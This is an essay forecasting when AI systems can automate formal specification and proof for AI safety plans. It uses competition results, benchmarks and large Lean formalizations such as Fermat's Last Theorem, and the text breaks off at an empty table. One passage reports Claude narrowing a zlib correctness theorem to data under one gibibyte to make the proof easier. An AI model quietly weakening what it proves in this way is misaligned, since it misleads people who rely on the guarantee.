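# Forecasting automated formalization and theorem proving for AI safety plans

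## How machines check proofs and why safety plans need a date

Formal verification uses computer-checkable mathematical proofs to show that a program or device meets its specification for every input the specification covers. It appeals to people who work on AI safety because a proof covers every case its statement describes, whereas tests only sample a system's behaviour. Experts used to write these proofs by hand, which took too much effort to be worthwhile for most software, but AI systems can now write many of them. Some safety plans assume that AI systems will soon be able to turn requirements into precise statements and prove that a system meets them, cheaply and on demand. Whether such a plan makes sense depends on when AI systems can do each part of this work.

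### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A formal statement is a claim in a language with fixed rules, so that software can process exactly what it asserts. When the claim concerns what a system must or must not do, it is a formal specification. People write formal statements and proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. A beginner's guide to Lean, overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, starts from about the smallest theorem possible:

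`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The statement is the part between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. Here, `sorry` marks a missing proof. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, Lean's name for the rule that everything equals itself, completes the theorem.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales explains that a proof is formal when it has been checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer does the checking. In a proof assistant, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by one of Lean's developers, says a kernel should be a few thousand lines of code, short enough for a person to audit completely. Errors in the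 rest of the system, including any AI that suggests the steps, do no harm because the kernel rejects a bad proof whatever its origin.

Checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. Each step names the rule it uses and the earlier results it relies on, so the checker only has to confirm that the rule applies. Someone looking for a proof has to choose the rule and results for each step, and might need only a handful of the more than 280,000 theorems in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has 20 steps and that 50 moves look plausible at each one. The checker examines 20 steps, but there are about 10^34 possible sequences of moves.

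The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows the widest gap between the time taken to find a proof and the time taken to check it. The hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of it 167 years later, on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long, though Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis takes only two lines. Andrew Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker went through the entire proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80.

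### Three tasks that forecasts confuse

A prediction that AI will "do formal mathematics" by some year can refer to any of three jobs.

One task is formalizing a statement, which means turning a sentence such as "every prime greater than 2 is odd" into a formal claim. The kernel is almost no help here, because it checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches what the author meant. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example in which an added assumption that the prime equals 4 turns the theorem into "every prime equal to 4 is odd". No such prime exists, so the claim is vacuously true and the kernel accepts a proof of it.

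Another job is formalizing a known proof, which means supplying the many steps that the published argument leaves human readers to fill in. This used to be extremely slow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) takes an old rule of thumb of forty hours per textbook page, assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as long, and estimates 132,800 person-hours for a 166-page paper from OpenAI. OpenAI's machines did it in 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, and elapsed hours are not the same as hours of labour, but no reasonable correction would close a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude. In another case, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did* reports that Anthropic's model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Such figures can leave out human preparation. An AI called Gauss took five days to finish formalizing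 a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions, but EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes a team that had been building a detailed plan of the proof since 2024.

The remaining job is finding a new proof, and the Riemann hypothesis is an example. That success did not require formalizing a statement at the end, because experts had already put the hypothesis into Mathlib and vetted it. A major advance in finding proofs can therefore bring no progress on the first job, formalizing statements.

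Safety plans involve a different mix of work from mathematics. An AI system rarely comes with a standard formal statement of what it should do, or with a published argument that it does it. A team has to write the statement from scratch and then find a new proof, which will probably be long and dull rather than deep. Dates for famous theorems are therefore only a partial guide to dates for safety proofs.

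### A sorting program that sorts nothing

Suppose an engineer wants a program *f* that takes a list of whole numbers and puts them in order. The obvious requirement is that the output is in order. The online textbook Software Foundations, in its chapter *Insertion Sort*, defines "sorted" with three rules. The empty list is sorted. Any list with one element is sorted. A list that begins with *x* and then *y* is sorted if *x* ≤ *y* and the part from *y* onwards is sorted. The engineer's specification is then:

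For every list *L*, sorted(*f*(*L*)).

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list also satisfies the ordering requirement. José Valim (2026) uses this program in *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs* to show how little a type signature guarantees. The proof takes one step, because *f*(*L*) is the empty list for every *L*, and the empty list is sorted by the first rule. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since the program meets its specification on every possible input, but the program is useless.

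A first repair adds that a number appears in the output exactly when it appears in the input. This version features in F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for another verification language, which also points out the remaining hole: a program may keep only one copy of a number that occurs several times. The full repair counts the copies:

For every list *L*, sorted(*f*(*L*)), and for every number *x*, count(*x*, *f*(*L*)) = count(*x*, *L*).

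The table below shows how the versions differ on the input [3, 1, 3]. Its last three columns show whether the program meets each specification on all inputs.

| Program | Output | Order only | Order and same members | Order and same counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return the empty list | [ ] | yes | no | no |
| Sort and drop repeats | [1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| Insertion sort | [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

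A proof that a program meets the repaired specification covers every finite list, including lists that no tester would think of. A list of whole numbers has only one arrangement in ascending order, so any two programs that meet the specification give the same output for every input.

The specification leaves out time and memory, and Software Foundations states explicitly that it proves nothing about either. A program that tried arrangements of the list one by one until it found a sorted one would meet the specification, but sorting 20 numbers this way could take more than two quintillion attempts.

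The engineer could not have proved that the specification was right, as an earlier edition of *Insertion Sort* acknowledges. The chapter's remedy is to define "sorted" in two different ways and prove that the definitions agree, which raises confidence. This would not have caught the program above, because both definitions concern only order and count the empty list as sorted.

Real software raises the same problem. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes an experiment in which Claude rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. The theorem applies only to data smaller than one gibibyte, a limit Claude added to make the proof easier to finish. The theorem also does not require compression to make data smaller, so a compressor and a decompressor that both left the data unchanged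 would satisfy it. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which provide some of the assurance that the theorem does not.

### Four links from intention to safety

A checked proof shows that an AI system is safe in the way people intended only if four conditions hold. The formal statement must be faithful, meaning that it says what its writers meant. A proof of it must exist, and someone or something must find it. The checker must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. And the formal description of the system's surroundings must match the world, because a proof about the system's effects is a proof about that description.

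Mathematics needs only the first three. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they asked whether the statement was right, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that exact statement, and whether the proof was valid. They did not have to check whether the zeta function matched anything in the physical world.

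Progress on faithfulness depends on people reading statements carefully, and so far nobody has found a way to avoid that. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, so a human can check the short, readable statement and leave the long proof to the machine. That seems right for a two-line theorem, but less clearly right for an AI system whose specification runs to hundreds of pages, where the reader must also notice what is missing, as in the sorting example.

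Finding proofs is the step that has improved fastest and the one most headlines are about. However good the search becomes, it cannot find a proof that a system meets its specification if the system does not. When a search fails, the team cannot tell from that alone whether the system violates its specification or the prover is too weak.

Soundness has improved quickly too. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. The usual defence is to run a proof through several independent checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner wanted a checker that was itself proven never to accept a false theorem. He began experimenting at the end of July, and by 20 November the resulting program was checking the Riemann proof. It helps that a checker is small and that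 its correctness is itself a mathematical question.

The match between model and world has no such advantage. Valim's tool proves facts about programs in the Erlang programming language, using a Lean model of how Erlang runs. He says the proofs hold if the translation, the model and the kernel have no bugs, and he tells users to expect some. People designed and documented Erlang, but a system that controls a power grid or advises patients needs a model of the grid or the patients, and only observation can show whether such a model is accurate. Omissions in a model matter as much as errors. An encryption library can return the right answer every time and still leak its secret key through how long it takes to run, and a proof in a model that leaves out running time won't reveal the leak.

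The links can therefore mature in different years, and a plan that needs all four has to wait for the last. If *t*₁ to *t*₄ are the dates at which they become good enough for some use, the plan's date is max(*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₄). Suppose, for illustration, that proof search and checkers are ready in 2027, faithful statements in 2029 and an adequate model in 2035. The plan then works in 2035, and faster proof search would not make it work sooner. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think the bottleneck has already moved from proofs to specification and modelling. They are specialists at a verification company that sells that kind of work, but the Lean evidence also suggests this.

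### What goes wrong without a date

A safety plan can expect automated proofs too early or too late. Suppose a laboratory intends to release a powerful system in 2029 only with a proof that it stays within certain limits, as proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" recommend. If proofs remain too expensive until 2032, the laboratory must either delay or release without one, and it may have neglected other safeguards in the meantime. A laboratory that expects them too late can spend years and a large budget on proof tools that general-purpose AI then makes redundant. Money spent on writing specifications or modeling the world is less exposed to that risk, as long as those steps remain slow.

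Let *p* be the probability that the capability comes too late without special effort, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of building it now. If building it now would reliably prevent the loss, it is worth doing when *C* < *pL*. Estimating *p* requires a forecast of when the capability will arrive, so a team with no view about dates cannot tell whether its budget is sensible.

Even people close to the work have found *p* hard to estimate. In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (2025) that he found it easy to imagine proof writing becoming fully automatic "in the next few years". At the time, the standard example of verified software had taken twenty person-years for 8,700 lines of code. The zlib result followed within three months, and Lean's developers had not expected it to be possible yet. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes Lean,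 wrote in his introduction to Taylor's guest post *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that in 2024 he would probably not have believed what the post describes. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof appeared 102 days later.

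## Competition mathematics and proving benchmarks

Mathematics competitions give the clearest record of how quickly AI systems learned to find proofs, because the problems are new each year and many people attempt the same ones. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two 4.5-hour sessions. In the Putnam Competition, North American undergraduates attempt twelve problems in six hours.

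### From silver in 2024 to full marks in 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. Its neural network reads the current state of a proof, proposes next steps and estimates how many steps remain (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A search program tries the proposals in Lean, follows the promising ones, and stops when it has a complete proof or reaches its computing limit.

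AlphaProof's network trained first on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. The next stage of training needed far more problems than people had ever formalized, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements, translating each problem many times. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from its successes. Mistranslations did little harm because they still produced definite statements to prove or disprove. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and the practice another 80,000.

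The AlphaProof team froze the system before the July 2024 Olympiad. Lean experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. They tried and failed all through the first day to translate one of them, about a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to refute the wrong ones.

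Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days, during which the system trained on machine-generated variants of the problem. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

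At the 2025 maths Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, reaching gold-medal level (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Both worked in ordinary mathematical prose, so nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language, but people had to mark the answers. ByteDance's Seed-Prover worked in Lean and left the geometry to a separate program. In a discussion of ByteDance's systems on the Lean community's forum (Davis and Myers, 2025), Myers, who had helped to judge AlphaProof, did not consider the geometry answer a Lean proof at all, so the formal score is hard to compare with others.

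AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom Math, received the problems of the 6 December 2025 Putnam competition as each half of the exam began. It proved eight of the twelve in Lean before time ran out and the other four in the following days, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). 4,335 students took the exam, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The median Putnam score is typically zero.

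In one of the twelve problems on the 2025 Putnam exam, every point of the plane is coloured red or green. Whenever three non-collinear points share a colour, the centre of the circle through them has that colour too. Contestants must show that the whole plane is one colour. Axiom's staff had not expected AxiomProver to solve this problem, because the system had no geometry engine. For another problem, about counting arrangements of numbers, AxiomProver used an idea that a person could sketch in a couple of paragraphs, but its Lean proof ran to 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the exam's first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens. Axiom does not say in its commentary who wrote the Lean statements.

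At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, RedNote's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia each scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей* ("It has caught up with people", 2026). The companies got the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit by a deadline. In a private test, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models and reported full marks for all of them.

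### Benchmarks of formal proof

A contest supplies six or twelve new problems a year. Benchmarks contain hundreds of older problems with formal statements, so a computer can do all the grading.

miniF2F, the oldest of the main benchmarks, takes most of its problems from school competitions. One problem is to prove that 7 never divides 2^*n* + 1. Researchers wrote the formal statements by hand, and a few were false, while others had contradictory assumptions. Hubert and colleagues corrected the set before testing AlphaProof on it. Published scores on the test half rose from 36.6% for an OpenAI system in 2022 to 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. On the corrected version, AlphaProof reached 96.3% with two chip-minutes per problem, and 99.6%, or all but one of the 244 problems, with 500 chip-days.

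ProofNet pairs English exercises from undergraduate textbooks with formal statements written by its creators, so it can test translation as well as proof. The best proving score in Wizwand's *Theorem proving*, a page that collects benchmark results, is 47.3%, which LongCat-Flash-Prover achieved with 32 attempts per problem. Textbook exercises are generally no harder than Putnam problems, so the score is probably low more because of which developers still run the test than because of what provers can do.

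PutnamBench was the most useful of the three for following progress in 2025. A team at the University of Texas at Austin formalized Putnam problems from 1962 onwards by hand, 640 at first and 672 now. When the team introduced *PutnamBench* in 2024, no method it tested solved more than 1% of them. Tsoukalas (2024), one of the benchmark's creators, called it a "hard open challenge". Logical Intelligence reported in *Aleph prover* (2026) that its prover Aleph finished the set on 25 August 2026. Aleph cost an average of $73.98 per problem, counting most failed attempts, and its most expensive proof cost $1,468.74.

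Along the way, Aleph corrected 28 of the 672 statements, about 4%. The company's staff checked each correction, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted them all. Specialists had written the statements carefully, other teams had used them for more than a year, and AlphaProof's developers had already found several mistakes in them.

Newer benchmarks differ in who writes the statements. For *FormalMATH* (2025), language models drafted more than 5,000 statements and people checked them. For lean-eval, which Lean hosts, contributors submit research-level theorems and reviewers vet each one. The theorems can be stated using Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of extra set-up. Most already have a proof on paper, such as John Milnor's result that a space can have the shape of the seven-dimensional sphere without being smoothly equivalent to it. The organisers hoped that public models would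 be unable to solve most of the set at launch. By late November 2026, Axiom Prover led the Lean leaderboard with 264 problems solved.

All these scores are hard to compare because the systems use different amounts of compute. Developers used to report "pass@*k*", the share of problems solved within *k* attempts. In a forum thread with Xue and Zhu (2026), one participant pointed out that *k* no longer means much, because a model can now call Lean, read the error and try again many times within one attempt. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per proof. The lean-eval rules require only correctness, so entrants can use as much compute as they like.

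### Estimating a rate of progress

A percentage is a poor scale for extrapolation because it cannot exceed 100 and changes slowly near both ends. The usual remedy is to plot the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of problems a prover solves. The log-odds are zero at 50%, and equal increases multiply the ratio of solved to unsolved problems by the same factor. When ability grows steadily and most problems are of medium difficulty, the percentage follows an S-shaped curve, while the log-odds follow a nearly straight line.

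The table applies this to PutnamBench. The scores for the middle three provers come from two more collections, Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* and *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*. Aleph's scores come from Logical Intelligence.

| Date | Prover | Solved | Percentage | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Best method tested | – | at most 1% | at most −4.60 |
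| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 7.1% | −2.57 |
| 26 September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 70.0% | 0.85 |
| 19 December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 87.9% | 1.98 |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | 99.4% | 5.12 |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | 100% | undefined |

A forecaster in late September 2025 who had only the July 2024 score and Hilbert's would have seen the log-odds rise by 5.45 in 14.3 months, or 0.38 a month. Extending that rate for another 2.8 months gives log-odds of 0.85 + 0.38 × 2.8 = 1.91, or 87%. Seed-Prover 1.5 scored 87.9% at the end of that period. A straight line through the percentages gives 83%, which is also close, but it passes 100% in April 2026 and is meaningless after that.

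The close match is partly luck. The same line gives 27% for the end of April 2025, when DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 7.1%, so progress was slower than the line before that spring and much faster afterward. Aleph beat the December prediction by almost eight points three days later. The starting figure also covers only the provers that the benchmark's creators could test. AlphaProof solved three Olympiad problems that month and would probably have scored well above 1%.

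Using more compute per problem also raises a score without any improvement in the prover. On a held-out part of PutnamBench, AlphaProof solved 27.9% of problems with two chip-minutes per problem and 56.1% with 500 chip-days per problem. This 360,000-fold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.19, equivalent to about three months of progress at the rate above. A trend line that mixes low-compute and high-compute runs can easily be wrong by that much.

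The method breaks down near the maximum score. One more success raises a prover's log-odds by 0.006 when it has solved half of the 672 problems, but by 0.29 when it has solved 668, which would correspond to three weeks of progress on the line above. Aleph's log-odds jumped from 2.90 to 5.12 in 15 days, which Logical Intelligence attributes to raising the limit per problem from $300 to $1,000 and correcting 12 faulty statements. Neither change is a sign of faster progress in proving. The log-odds become infinite at 672 solved, so the series ends there. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a system's ability, so it cannot distinguish a prover that can just manage the Putnam from one that can settle research problems.

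### Open problems

As scores on existing benchmarks neared their maximum, attention turned to unsolved problems. Epoch AI built a benchmark from such problems, and its *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as evidence that AI systems had made significant contributions by themselves by July 2026. By August, AI had solved 3 of the benchmark's 50 problems, according to Understanding AI. The same month, OpenAI released results on ten open problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. AlphaProof had searched for proofs in Lean, but OpenAI's model formalized its arguments only after finding them, so formal proof had become a way to check results that AI reached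 by other means.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, not from AI alone.

An older estimate, from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gives notable conjectures a half-life of about 100 years. The chance that a conjecture is resolved in a given six months is then 1 − 2^(−0.005), or about 0.35%, so the expected number of resolutions among 100 such problems is about one third. The observed number is roughly 90 times that. The two lists contain different problems, and AI Impacts warns of several biases in its own data, but no plausible correction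 would remove a factor of 90.

Counterexamples are a minority of AI results in the data cited here. This matters for verification, where the aim is usually to prove that something holds in every case. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder attributes a fifth of the AI results to counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share at 21% in a large release by OpenAI in October 2026.

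Estimating the chance that a prover will settle a particular statement requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and developers rarely publish the number of attempts. The October release is an exception, reporting that OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. The company had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, presumably for different problems. For someone who needs a specific theorem by a certain date, these two rates and the gap between them are more informative than the list of famous problems solved.

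### Why proving results say little about specifications

In almost every result above, the prover started from a statement that somebody else had written. Contest organisers spend months making sure that a problem has one clear meaning, and famous conjectures have had decades of scrutiny. Some other problems have not been checked this carefully. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of the problems Paul Erdős posed, had to work out the most sensible version of some of them before anyone could say they were solved.

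The best evidence in this record about translation into Lean comes from AlphaProof, but it is old. Before the 2024 Olympiad, the team gave its translation system 50 representative IMO problems and asked a panel of Lean experts to judge one attempt at each. The system got 60% right overall, 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics. At the contest, it correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof later proved. Today's models are surely better, but there are no later competition data on translation to show by how much. Competitions reward proofs, which a kernel can check automatically, while judging translations still took a panel of experts.

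Some benchmark errors are also easier to detect than others. If a faulty statement is false, a strong prover will find a counterexample, as Aleph did for 15 of the PutnamBench statements. If the fault makes the statement too easy, the prover proves it and the score goes up. To catch that kind of error, a person or a system has to compare the formal statement with the English. Aleph had the English text of every problem, and its accepted corrections are evidence that AI can help with this comparison. But a team specifying an AI system rarely has an exact original to compare against, as Aleph did.

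The lean-eval problem that comes closest to testing specification asks the prover to supply definitions as well as proofs, including a definition of the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object associated with the curve. But the people who set the problem still did the essential part by listing the properties that the definition must satisfy. If they had left out an important one, a useless definition could have passed, as the empty-list program did in the sorting example.

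Companies that sell provers acknowledge the limit. Axiom calls Olympiad problems "closed" and contrasts them with research, which also requires choosing the definitions. Logical Intelligence built Aleph to verify software, which it describes as translating requirements into Lean and then proving them. Aleph's PutnamBench result covers only the proving step, and the company cautions that the translation must also be right.

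## Fermat's Last Theorem and the growth of formal libraries

Competition problems and most benchmark problems use definitions that Mathlib already contains. Research mathematics often uses definitions that Mathlib lacks, so formalizing a research proof usually requires formalizing much of the theory behind it first. As a result, most large formalizations took years until 2025.

### The human pace

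Volunteers started Mathlib in 2017. It had 1.9 million lines of code in August 2025, according to *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), and about 2.3 million a year later. Math, Inc. reported about 350,000 theorems and definitions and over 600 contributors in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025). By August 2026 Mathlib had 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors, according to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026). The total number of theorems and definitions thus grew by about a fifth in ten months.

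Mathlib's growth accelerated in its early years, but Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* that it has since settled to a roughly constant number of lines a year. One likely reason is that somebody has to review every contribution, and the library has 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept changes.

Famous theorems took a long time to formalize. Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent 11 years, from 2003 to 2014, formalizing the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) gives five years for the four colour theorem, six for the odd order theorem in algebra, and a year and a half for the first formalization of the prime number theorem. Most of the work on the Kepler conjecture went into supporting definitions and lemmas. The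 team that checked a recent theorem of Peter Scholze's had to formalize large parts of a new theory before it could state the theorem.

People could also formalize new mathematics quickly. According to *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, a team led by Terence Tao formalized the main result of a 33-page paper in three weeks in 2023, before Tao and his co-authors had submitted it to a journal. More than 20 people worked on small pieces of the proof, and Mathlib probably already contained most of what they needed.

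### From a human plan to the paper alone

The prime number theorem gives the approximate number of primes below any large number, and a strong version also puts a tight limit on the error. Tao and Alex Kontorovich organised volunteers to formalize the theorem in Lean, partly because Kevin Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem would need related results. Kontorovich explains in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that progress depended on software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend. At a workshop, participants spent five eight-hour days on the remaining goals and finished one proof of the theorem. So the work had been slow partly because volunteers had little time for it.

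The strong version was still missing after about 18 months. Math, Inc.'s AI system Gauss completed it in three weeks in 2025, with about 25,000 lines of Lean. Math, Inc. acknowledges that people provided "targeted human scaffolding" and reviewed the main lemmas and strategies. Min and colleagues point out that such scaffolding breaks a proof into very small lemmas, in a style closer to code than to a textbook, and takes experts a long time to write.

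Gauss's next large project was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs. For eight dimensions, it started with a detailed human plan and much finished code, and the human team had expected to need another six months. For 24 dimensions, Math, Inc. (2026) gave Gauss only the original paper, and the formalization took two weeks. Less than six months earlier, Gauss had been working from a lemma-by-lemma human plan. The 24-dimensional formalization came to about 120,000 lines, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*.

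### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A solution would produce an equation called a Frey curve. Wiles and Richard Taylor showed that such a curve must be "modular", meaning that it corresponds to a certain kind of highly symmetric function. Kenneth Ribet had proved that if the curve is modular, a simpler function of this kind must also exist. No such simpler function exists, so there can be no solution.

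On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized the whole argument. In the first, failed attempts, the agents made some progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had built with his group at Columbia University.

Prove2Me, a platform described by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), stores each theorem's formal statement separately from its proof. An agent working on a hard theorem can submit a proof that relies on easier theorems nobody has proved yet. Lean checks that the hard theorem follows from the easier ones, which then become new tasks for any agent. Once they all have proofs, the platform marks the hard theorem as proved. In an ordinary Lean project, a change to one file forces Lean to recompile every file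 that depends on it, and agents have to queue to merge their changes. Gloeckle and colleagues had this queuing problem when they used thousands of agents to formalize a textbook.

DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, takes the result as evidence that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The lab has an interest in that conclusion, but the failed attempts support it. A forecaster who looked only at the model's ability would have missed the change in environment that made the difference.

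The successful run lasted from 7 August to the evening of 17 August. Dozens of agents wrote statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional remarks about priorities, but no other mathematics or Lean. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output and proved about 30,300 theorems. The final proof uses 29,511 of these theorems and has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate.

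The agents usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any agent started proving it. Errors like this can waste days of work, but the kernel keeps them out of the finished proof.

Anthropic's staff then recompiled everything as a single project outside the platform. They also used one tool to compare the final statement with a reference version and another to recheck the proof with an independently written kernel. Buzzard compiled the code himself and reported in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that "it checks out".

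The agents' own estimates during the run were far too long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives several examples:

- On day 4 the project rated Ribet's theorem as months of work. The agents finished it on day 11.
- On the morning of day 5 the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem of Barry Mazur's. The last part was done that evening.
- On day 10 an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes over a step that another agent had estimated at weeks, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

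Claude chose most of the excerpts in that document and may have favoured surprising ones. Even so, agents made these estimates in the middle of the work, with full access to the plan, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Buzzard's project had a much longer schedule. A British research council gave him £1 million to run it from October 2024 to September 2029, and he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Claude finished 22 months into that period and proved the older results too.

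The two projects have slightly different aims, however. Buzzard is following a more modern proof, adding general definitions to Mathlib and writing a guide to the argument for human readers, and all of that work continues. Claude also relied on existing human work, following the Imperial College project's plan for its opening step and adapting 106 files from that project and from an earlier human formalization that covers many of the exponents.

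### What the intermediate results state

The kernel and the comparison tool settle whether Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but not whether the intermediate theorems match the theorems of the same names in the literature. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Justin Asher, 2026) compares selected parts of the proof with the papers. One AI agent reported the differences between a paper and the Lean code, and a second agent challenged the report by checking it against both.

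Asher found that the code follows the classical strategy but often proves only what Fermat's Last Theorem needs. For example, the standard exposition defines a modular curve by equivalent geometric properties, such as the existence of a certain map onto the curve. The Lean version requires a function whose coefficients match numbers calculated from the curve at all but a limited set of primes. Mathematicians know how to get from one definition to the other, but Asher did not find that step in the code. The code proves other results only for Frey curves. He found no mathematical errors among the differences he investigated.

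This does no harm to Fermat's Last Theorem itself, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers and powers. A strange definition in the middle can make the proof harder to follow but cannot change what it proves. Someone who wanted to use the intermediate theorem about modular curves elsewhere would have to read its definitions first. Anthropic's documentation also warns users not to cite intermediate results like this one as formalizations of the general classical theorems.

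### The cost of a page

The clearest cost figures come from the textbook that Gloeckle and colleagues formalized, which has about 500 pages of graduate-level combinatorics. The agents took a week and used about $100,000 worth of computing. By the old rule of thumb of forty hours per textbook page, one person would need 500 × 40 = 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. The calculation below assumes that an hour of expert time costs $50.

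| | People | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time per page | 40 working hours | 20 minutes of elapsed time |
| Cost per page | $2,000 | $200 |
| Cost of the book | $1 million | $100,000 |

The cost saving may be less than tenfold. Gloeckle and colleagues estimated only that the computing cost no more than the salaries of a human team. The gain in speed is much larger and more certain, because thousands of agents can work at once and few institutions could hire even fifty Lean experts.

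The Fermat run seems to have cost about as much per page. A commenter on Hacker News multiplied six billion tokens by $50 per million, the list price of a comparable model, and got about $300,000. Buzzard describes the underlying literature as thousands of pages. If that means 3,000, the cost was about $100 a page. This estimate leaves out input tokens, failed attempts and staff time, and it uses a list price rather than Anthropic's own costs.

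Individuals can carry out smaller projects. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### What library size predicts

The size of Mathlib would have been a poor predictor of when Fermat's Last Theorem was formalized. The table lists four formalizations written wholly or partly by AI systems, with the size of Mathlib at about the time of each.

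| Date | Formalization | Lines | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
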